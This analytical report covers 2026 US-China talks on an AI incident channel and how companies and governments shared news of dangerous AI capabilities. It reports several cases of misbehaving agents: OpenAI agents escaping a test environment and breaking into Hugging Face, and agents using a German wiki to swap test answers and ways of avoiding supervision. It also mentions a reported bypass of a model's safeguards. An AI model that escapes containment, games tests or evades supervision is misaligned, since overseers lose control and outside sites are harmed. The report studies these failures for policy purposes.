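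Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement revealed nothing about either arsenal and provided for no inspections. It covered the decision to launch but not the sensors and communications that inform it. They also noted that each country had co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year. At that point, the United States was working with China on AI both in private and at the General Assembly.

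### From a proposal to an agreement

Donald Trump's second administration held no official AI talks with China until 2026. A week before Trump visited Beijing in May, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that both governments were considering them. Accounts differ on what the summit settled. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the two leaders agreed to launch talks between their governments, while *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Both could be right if Trump and Xi agreed in principle and left the details to officials. Officials still had no firm dates in late July. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*,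 specialists wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the summit's new channels.

Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

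Less than two weeks later, Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The mechanism was still only a proposal, but he said the two countries had established an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave a vaguer account, describing "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations.

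The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Beijing had not commented when early reports such as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) appeared, which may explain why some coverage treated the channel as an American announcement. On 26 September Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) confirmed the channel in almost the same words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes the agreement to both governments.

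The two governments therefore reached an agreement in September, but only to set up a channel. Neither text describes the channel as open, gives a date for opening it or requires either government to use it.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which differ in small ways. The next meeting of the dialogue is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The American text also refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

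### Did the November session take place?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The article didn't mention a session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel. On CNBC the next day, Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as a major achievement, but he didn't announce a session either.

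The same series of summits also created a Board of Trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the board first met by video on 13 November and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. But as of early December, neither government appears to have announced a comparable AI meeting or published any decisions from one. The leaders' own conversation may have counted as the promised exchange on AI, or officials may have met without announcing it.

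### What the two governments agreed and what they left out

The incident channel is for alerts, while the dialogue covers subjects such as testing. Chinese statements include only some of what American officials have described.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Established | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
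| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Not among the September outcomes or in Xinhua's Shenzhen report |
| Human control of military AI | Trump and Xi agreed on it in Shenzhen | Xi called for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |
| Export controls on AI chips | Tightened in the week of the Shenzhen summit | Not among the September outcomes |

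The understanding on military AI is the least certain item. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then referring to "major military actions" and "major military operations". A drone that chose and destroyed one vehicle without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the others. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

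The cooperation did not cover chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Washington evidently did not offer to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese warnings, or at least did not get far enough to announce such an offer.

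George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the governments could address the more sensitive subjects of distillation and the use of AI in weapons once they trusted each other more. On either subject, one side would have to discuss something it wants to hide. For example, an American official who described exactly how investigators detected distillation would help Chinese companies avoid detection next time.

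### An alert system without definitions

The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet has no definition, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has specified what each side would tell the other. Descriptions of the incidents have also changed. The American proposal of 20 September covered incidents that could affect national security, the agreed texts refer to AI incidents without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents.

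If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and secretly used a foreign university's computers, a government might decide that the incident did not threaten national security. It is also unclear whether the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have justified an alert. A strict threshold for alerts could leave out early signs of trouble, while a loose one could overwhelm officials with minor reports and would require each government to reveal more about its companies' failures.

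Neither September text names the offices that will send and receive alerts. Treasury officials and He, who oversees economic policy, prepared the agreement, but they are not obvious choices to judge at short notice whether a model has escaped. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommended designated contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents. He argued that the two countries don't need to trust each other's strategic intentions first, because the system is based on vulnerabilities they share.

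The two militaries separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Neither government has said which communication channel it would use if a military AI system malfunctioned or a civilian model broke into a military network, so officials could lose time deciding whom to call.

Lim and Kok say the absence of private companies is another gap. If a developer waits a week before telling US officials that its agent has escaped, the US government cannot warn China during that week. Reporting quickly could also hurt the company, because a foreign government would learn from the alert that the company's product had failed.

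No published text specifies what should follow an alert either. The recipient need not reply, investigate, disconnect computers or hold back from retaliating. Lim and Kok note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China also refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The 1971 nuclear accident agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union at least made some warnings compulsory.

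Even if the other government answered the call, it might not believe the warning. A government that had launched a cyberattack could claim that an AI agent had escaped by accident. A government whose agent really had escaped might have to prove it by handing over records of what the agent did and how it got out, which could expose weaknesses in the developer's safeguards. A warning without those records is safer to send but gives the recipient less reason to hold back.

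### Why the two governments say they are talking

Bessent said on 20 September that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky. He has also argued that talks are possible because the United States leads in AI. A leader can discuss risks without fearing that it will lose the race by doing so, and the country behind has a reason to listen. But he may also have said this to reassure Americans who think that talking to China is a sign of weakness. If Bessent is right, the talks could become harder as China catches up. According to models in which close rivals race hardest, that is also when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

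After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Such attacks give Washington a practical reason to want warnings from Beijing in particular, because few other governments have authority over companies whose models could do as much damage to American networks.

Some former American officials value the talks for the insight they give into Beijing. Even if neither side ever sends an alert, American negotiators can learn which ministries have authority over AI, which accidents worry Chinese officials and how much those officials know about their own companies. Chinese negotiators can learn the same things about Washington, and a detailed question can reveal what the person asking doesn't know. Both sides learn less at a large UN meeting, where delegates mostly read prepared statements.

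China has presented the talks more positively than Washington has. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's reaction to the September agreement. Chen told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem in the competition. Even if the alerts achieve little, regular talks benefit Beijing by giving it a place to complain about chip controls, as it did in Geneva, and by treating China as the other main AI power.

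Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The channel was easy for him to accept because it does not require any American company to slow down or change a model.

### Secrecy, regulation or convenience

Trump met Xi on the same day he told Asia-Pacific leaders that regulation would not hold American AI back. After the Washington summit, Kratsios had already supported diplomacy on AI but written that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. He applied this limit to the new talks with China as well as to larger forums.

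Stan also reports that the United States asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. The G20 has restricted membership, and several members have chip suppliers, testing institutes or AI companies. If Washington mainly feared leaks, it could have proposed careful sharing among some of them. Its request fits its dislike of outside rules better than a fear of leaks.

But that dislike doesn't fully explain why the channel has only two members, because an alert system sets no rules, no matter how many governments receive its warnings. Washington may also want to control who learns of its accidents. In September Bessent described the two countries by their rank in AI, which suggests that he cared about what China can offer.

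The channel may include only two governments simply because trade delegations set it up. Bessent and He were already negotiating over tariffs, and their leaders needed results for a series of summits. Xinhua's list of outcomes places the AI agreement between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. A channel between their two governments was the easiest kind for the delegations to agree on, and they could have done so without considering whether other countries, such as Canada or Kenya, might leak a warning.

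Statements about human control of weapons provide a better test, because they reveal no secrets. The United States made one with China in 2024, voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command in December 2025 and, by Bessent's account, reached a wider understanding with China in November 2026. Fear of leaks can't explain the vote. The United States may have objected to the resolution's wording, but it also seems more comfortable making such promises to one rival than to the UN, which could build on them. The statements made under Biden and Trump were similar, which suggests that domestic politics doesn't fully explain US policy either, at least toward Beijing.

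The channel would be much better evidence for the claim about security secrets if the two governments had used it to exchange facts they kept from everyone else, but neither has acknowledged doing so. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel an achievable way to build confidence but questions whether the governments will use it effectively.

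### Countries outside the channel

Neither September text provides for sharing the alerts with other countries or including them in the dialogue. The texts don't prohibit passing on a warning, so Washington could relay one to its allies and Beijing to its partners, but neither government has publicly committed to doing so. Chen told Sedensky that the alert mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Following it would create similar channels without giving those countries access to this one.

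Washington has instead offered other countries AI technology. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation in Delhi promised allies advanced "sovereign" AI. A government that buys an American model gets a useful tool, but the offer gives it no right to be told when a similar model has escaped or attacked someone.

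No excluded government appears to have publicly demanded the alerts, and outside criticism has focused on whether the channel would work. Harjani, for example, told Lim and Kok that companies would keep competing and security concerns would remain, but in the remarks they quote he did not ask for Singapore to be included. There have been no known alerts to share, so exclusion has not yet deprived any country of a warning. If an agent escaped, Japan could hope to hear from Washington and Pakistan from Beijing. A country close to neither would have to wait for a public announcement or discover the agent on its own computers.

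## Who was told about dangerous AI capabilities and incidents in 2026

No alerts are known to have passed through the channel between Washington and Beijing. But American companies and officials had to decide several times in 2026 whom to tell about a dangerous model or a runaway agent, and four of these cases are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. They involve a model that finds software flaws, a way around another model's safeguards, AI agents that escaped from tests, and new weaknesses in encryption. In most of them a company had the information before any government did, so they also help show whether companies, rather than states, hold the important secrets.

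### Mythos and the queue for access

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

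Anthropic publicly announced that the model had this ability and published a long account of its tests. It restricted only the model itself, which anyone with access could use to find new flaws. In Guest and Williams's terms, the company accepted capability disclosure and tried to prevent proliferation. China learned of an important American strength on the same day as everyone else, and the US government either didn't object to the announcement or couldn't prevent it.

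The launch partners were all American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Their products are used almost everywhere. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, computers in Nairobi can install the update too, so a country could benefit from the programme without its government learning anything.

Among foreign authorities, Britain's AI Security Institute had the most access. It tested the model in April and published its assessment, and The Decoder reported that the institute had already acted on its findings. In talks with Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, Anthropic explained how the model worked but didn't let the office test it. Anthropic also promised British financial institutions access, according to The Paypers.

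The European Commission waited longer. By May it had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, while OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic also turned down an invitation to discuss the risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman quoted by IAPP, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Two American companies thus responded differently to the same officials about the same kind of danger in the same month. This is good evidence that company choice mattered, although the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

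In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access to Mythos. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the roughly 50 that already had the model. Information Age, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and NATO among the organisations. The Free Press Journal adds Australia and Canada. Most of these countries are American allies, but organisations in India and Switzerland, which are not, joined in the same round as those in Germany.

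Anthropic said it chose these organisations based on need. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for several weeks before the expansion, so the government had some chance to influence the list, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

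The programme now had about 200 members, more than the United Nations. The large number of recipients was evidently not an obstacle in itself, at least when the owner could check each one's security. This is to be expected, because the risk of a leak depends heavily on the least careful recipient. Sharing access to a model is also safer than sharing a secret. Anthropic can cut off a customer because the weights stay on servers that it or its cloud partners control, but nobody can take back a secret once a government has learned it.

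### An order that cut off every foreigner

The US government soon used that power. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

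The sensitive information in this case was a weakness in a safeguard. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says someone had apparently shown the government a way to bypass Fable's restrictions. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials gave the company only spoken evidence. Anthropic thought the bypass was trivial. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Either way, officials shared little even with the one organisation that could repair the safeguard.

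America treated its allies no better than its rivals. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private testers, but Britons still lost access with everyone else. ENISA, which had been due to join the programme less than two weeks earlier, was also cut off, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concluded that continued access depended on the export rule rather than merit.

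The US lifted the restrictions in two steps, starting with American organizations. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). There were more than 100 of them, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and foreign customers began to regain access the next day.

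MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with the government. Lutnick also wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A foreign hospital or power company that relied on such a model for its defence had no say in those talks.

The order shows less distrust of allies than it may seem to. Export controls regulate what foreigners receive, so a government that chooses them because they are its quickest tool will restrict foreigners whether or not it distrusts them. If the government feared that attackers would use the bypass, restricting foreigners was also a poor way to stop them, because criminals can be American and most British engineers are harmless. Still, the government could have exempted close allies on 26 June, when it exempted trusted American organisations,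 and it chose to wait.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to the British institute, although similar American bodies got to test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times. At first only selected American organisations could use the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

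Britain was as close an ally in September as it had been in April, and its testers were just as skilled. They had recently shown their value by recording 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5, according to eWeek. If countries learn more when they have more to offer, Britain should have kept its access. The company may have wanted to avoid another quarrel with Washington, or it may have had commercial reasons, but the published accounts don't establish which. Either way, Britain's access depended on an American company's goodwill, and skilled testing could help earn that goodwill but couldn't guarantee it.

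### OpenAI's agents and the European authorities

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody detected the intrusion for more than a week. OpenAI then disclosed it to the public and to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The EU therefore received an official report of the accident directly from the developer, even though it is not a leading AI power.

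In an earlier incident, which began in May, a swarm of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers, as a message board to swap answers to test questions and ways of avoiding supervision. They made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, but outside researchers worked out what had happened only in late August. Seetharaman and Satter made the incident public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

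On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the site (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Regnier said the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and in close contact with the company (The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026), but he would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats that date as the crucial fact. A report in June would mean the law had worked and the Commission had kept the matter confidential, whereas European officials may have learned of the incident from the news if the report came in September.

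The accounts also conflict. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the German-language site at all. Euractiv may have meant that the company failed to report it before the story broke, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Euractiv also reported that independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report about this. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations.

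EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. But the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and Euractiv suggests OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly. The company did not tell Nolan's magazine when it had learned of its agents' activity on the German wiki, DseWiki. In a public statement, it argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

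The people whose sites the agents had used seem to have heard last. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (9 September) quotes Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, as saying that OpenAI had not contacted him. The article also describes affected sites belonging to two Polish tech workers and the University of Toronto, which said it was looking into the matter. Canada is outside the EU, so Canadian officials could not rely on the AI Office's reporting rule for a warning.

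A general account of any of these incidents would have helped attackers very little. The agents on DseWiki, for example, left spam and shared tricks for cheating on tests, on pages that anyone could read. OpenAI's silence protected its reputation more than anybody's security, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the US government asked for it. This makes company secrecy a more likely explanation than state secrecy.

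American legislators were no better informed than the Europeans. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. Nolan reports that no American law required disclosure. If OpenAI did file a European report before September, a regulator outside the leading AI powers had information that members of Congress had requested and not received.

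Even so, there was much the Commission did not know. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents, including whether any EU organisations were among the victims, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission took three months to ask about EU victims, which is a long time for a warning system. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations were expected in December or January.

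### Weaknesses in encryption

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

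Fear of leaks is more convincing here than in any of the other cases. A company can fix a flaw in its own software with an update, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, and banks, hospitals and armies in every country may depend on that method. A spy agency can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption.

The NSA may have a second motive. It protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and a weakness that few others knew about would help it read them. Either motive would lead the agency to make the same request, and after the Dual EC affair, in which it promoted a random-number generator whose output its designer could predict, other governments have reason to wonder which motive is behind this one.

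Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but says no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America would leave defenders worse informed without stopping a capable rival from finding the same weakness. Her argument is strongest for weaknesses that a similar model elsewhere could find with similar effort. A discovery that took an unreleased model and a vast amount of computing might stay private for longer. Careful disclosure still has to start with a small group, so she and the NSA may disagree more about whether the research should continue than about who should be told first.

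A month earlier, Google DeepMind had publicly announced two weaknesses in an older form of encryption. Its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found them within weeks. The weaknesses affect RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its factors, when that number is only 1,024 binary digits long. One gets past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys of this length in bulk. The American standards agency, NIST, stopped approving such keys for new signatures more than a decade ago. Careful users had therefore already moved to longer keys, and the announcement gave the others a reason to switch soon.

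In these two cases, laboratories kept quiet about weaknesses that might still be dangerous and talked openly about weaknesses in a method already being phased out, as they would if they feared misuse. But different companies made the two decisions, and DeepMind might just be more willing to publish, so one pair of cases can't show whether fear of misuse explains the difference.

### Rules for passing on a warning

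American rules leave much of the disclosure of dangerous capabilities and incidents to private negotiation. The executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for early access to models and disclaims any licensing requirement. The process for designating "covered frontier models" is classified, so allies can't easily check which abilities American officials consider dangerous or compare that judgement with their own tests.

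The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. That kept the information from Americans too, which suggests the secrecy was not aimed only at other countries.

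G7 leaders met at Évian in June while the order against Anthropic was in force, and six of the seven represented people it had cut off. The summit covered incident sharing, but discussing it does not oblige anyone to report incidents. When the activity on DseWiki came to light that September, the Commission referred to a report from OpenAI under EU law, not to a warning through the G7.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has a more established practice of warning others. In May 2023 the five countries' security agencies jointly published a warning about Chinese state hackers in American infrastructure, with technical signs that defenders anywhere could look for. In April 2024 they published joint advice on running AI systems securely. Neither document concerned a particular frontier model, but the same method could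 be used to warn about one, because a few trusted agencies compare secret evidence and then release the part that defenders need. A joint warning is also more credible than one from a single government with an interest in the outcome.

All four cases involve American companies, but Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents. China's rules would also affect who was told about them. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. It also forbids anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company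 had not promptly told the ministry too.

A Chinese company with a model like Mythos would therefore have much less freedom to choose foreign partners and tell them about flaws. But the law covers flaws in products, not every kind of AI accident. It might not apply to an agent that left messages on somebody's website.

### Alliance, need, skill or company choice

The table lists Hugging Face separately from the German-language site, and the newer encryption weaknesses separately from the old RSA keys, because different people learned of each at different times.

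| Case | Sensitive matter | Who had it first | Who learned or got access early | Who came later | Who was left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | A tool that finds software flaws | Anthropic | American companies; Britain's testing institute | Organisations in over 15 more countries, and ENISA | The BSI and the European Commission in spring |
| The June order | A way round Fable's safeguards | Whoever found it, then the US government | Anthropic, by word of mouth | The public, in outline, from Anthropic | Foreign users, including allies |
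| Hugging Face | An incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The EU's AI Office and the public | The Commission, which asked for more in October | Any European victims still unidentified |
| German-language site | An incident | OpenAI; the site's moderators saw the edits | Outside researchers | The public on 4 September; the Commission by 7 September | The site's host, as of 9 September |
| New encryption weaknesses | Unrepaired vulnerabilities | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government | The public, without the details | Defenders outside the restricted circle |
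| Old RSA keys | Vulnerabilities in an outdated method | Google DeepMind | The public | | |

Alliances explain little of this. They might explain why Britain tested Mythos early, but Germany is also an ally and had to wait. When the US government made the decision itself, in June, it drew the line between Americans and all foreigners, including allies. But the public record probably understates the role of alliances. The NSA has shared secrets with its British counterpart for decades, and British officials could have learned about the encryption weaknesses without a public announcement.

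Needing information or access helped most when a company had time to plan. Anthropic's June list gave priority to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Leitner and the operators of the other sites needed to know what the agents had done to their pages, but they had little to offer OpenAI in return and no power over it. ENISA needed Mythos as much on 12 June as it had on 2 June, but it still lost access.

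Britain's technical skill got it an early look but didn't guarantee it another. Company choice explains more of the Mythos and OpenAI cases than any other factor, but the companies made those choices with the US government's likely reaction in mind. After June, they also knew that the government could stop their foreign sales overnight. It is therefore hard to say how freely Anthropic made its decision in September.

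The most promising result for states that don't lead in AI came from the EU's AI Act. The EU trains few of the most capable models, but OpenAI wants to sell there, so the EU can demand reports as a condition of doing business. Brussels got an official account of the Hugging Face breach without offering the United States any secret in exchange. The threat of a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales gives the demand some force. However, the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. According to Stanciuc, legal experts have questioned whether the Commission's powers cover such tests. If they don't, the duty to report may not apply to escapes during internal testing.

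## How long AI secrets last and what other countries control

Hiding an AI capability gives a leading state an advantage only while others lack it. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, the advantage lasts only those few months. The claim about security secrets also assumes that non-leading states have too little to offer in return for information. Researchers have published figures relevant to both assumptions, although they collected most of them for other purposes.

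### How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through its developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models on general benchmarks. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

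The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cyber index kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on its own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude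 Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights were released in November performed about as well as a closed model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, perhaps without meaning to, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

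All these researchers compared models that the public could use, so their results are a weaker guide to how long a fully secret model would stay ahead. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of catching up partly by training on the output of competitors' models, which they couldn't do with a model that nobody outside its company can query. A secret model might therefore keep its lead longer. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between an ability's first appearance and its free release is longer than the published lags, and a government that learned of the ability at once could give a longer warning.

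A military planner might highly value a lead of even a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. At the current rate of progress, that means the best closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. But AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), which put the lag at roughly half a year, argues that keeping a model secret achieves little if others quickly replicate it. Kimi is also Chinese, so on Raschka's index China trails the public American models by three months at most. The US government can't be hiding much from China by refusing to discuss abilities that Kimi already has.

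### Six months of silence or six months of warning

Suppose an American laboratory finds that its newest model can break into a common type of hospital software, and that an open-weight model will be able to do the same in six months. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the world's hospitals need 12 months of steady work to repair the software, and that attackers would do $100 million of damage a month if none had repaired it.

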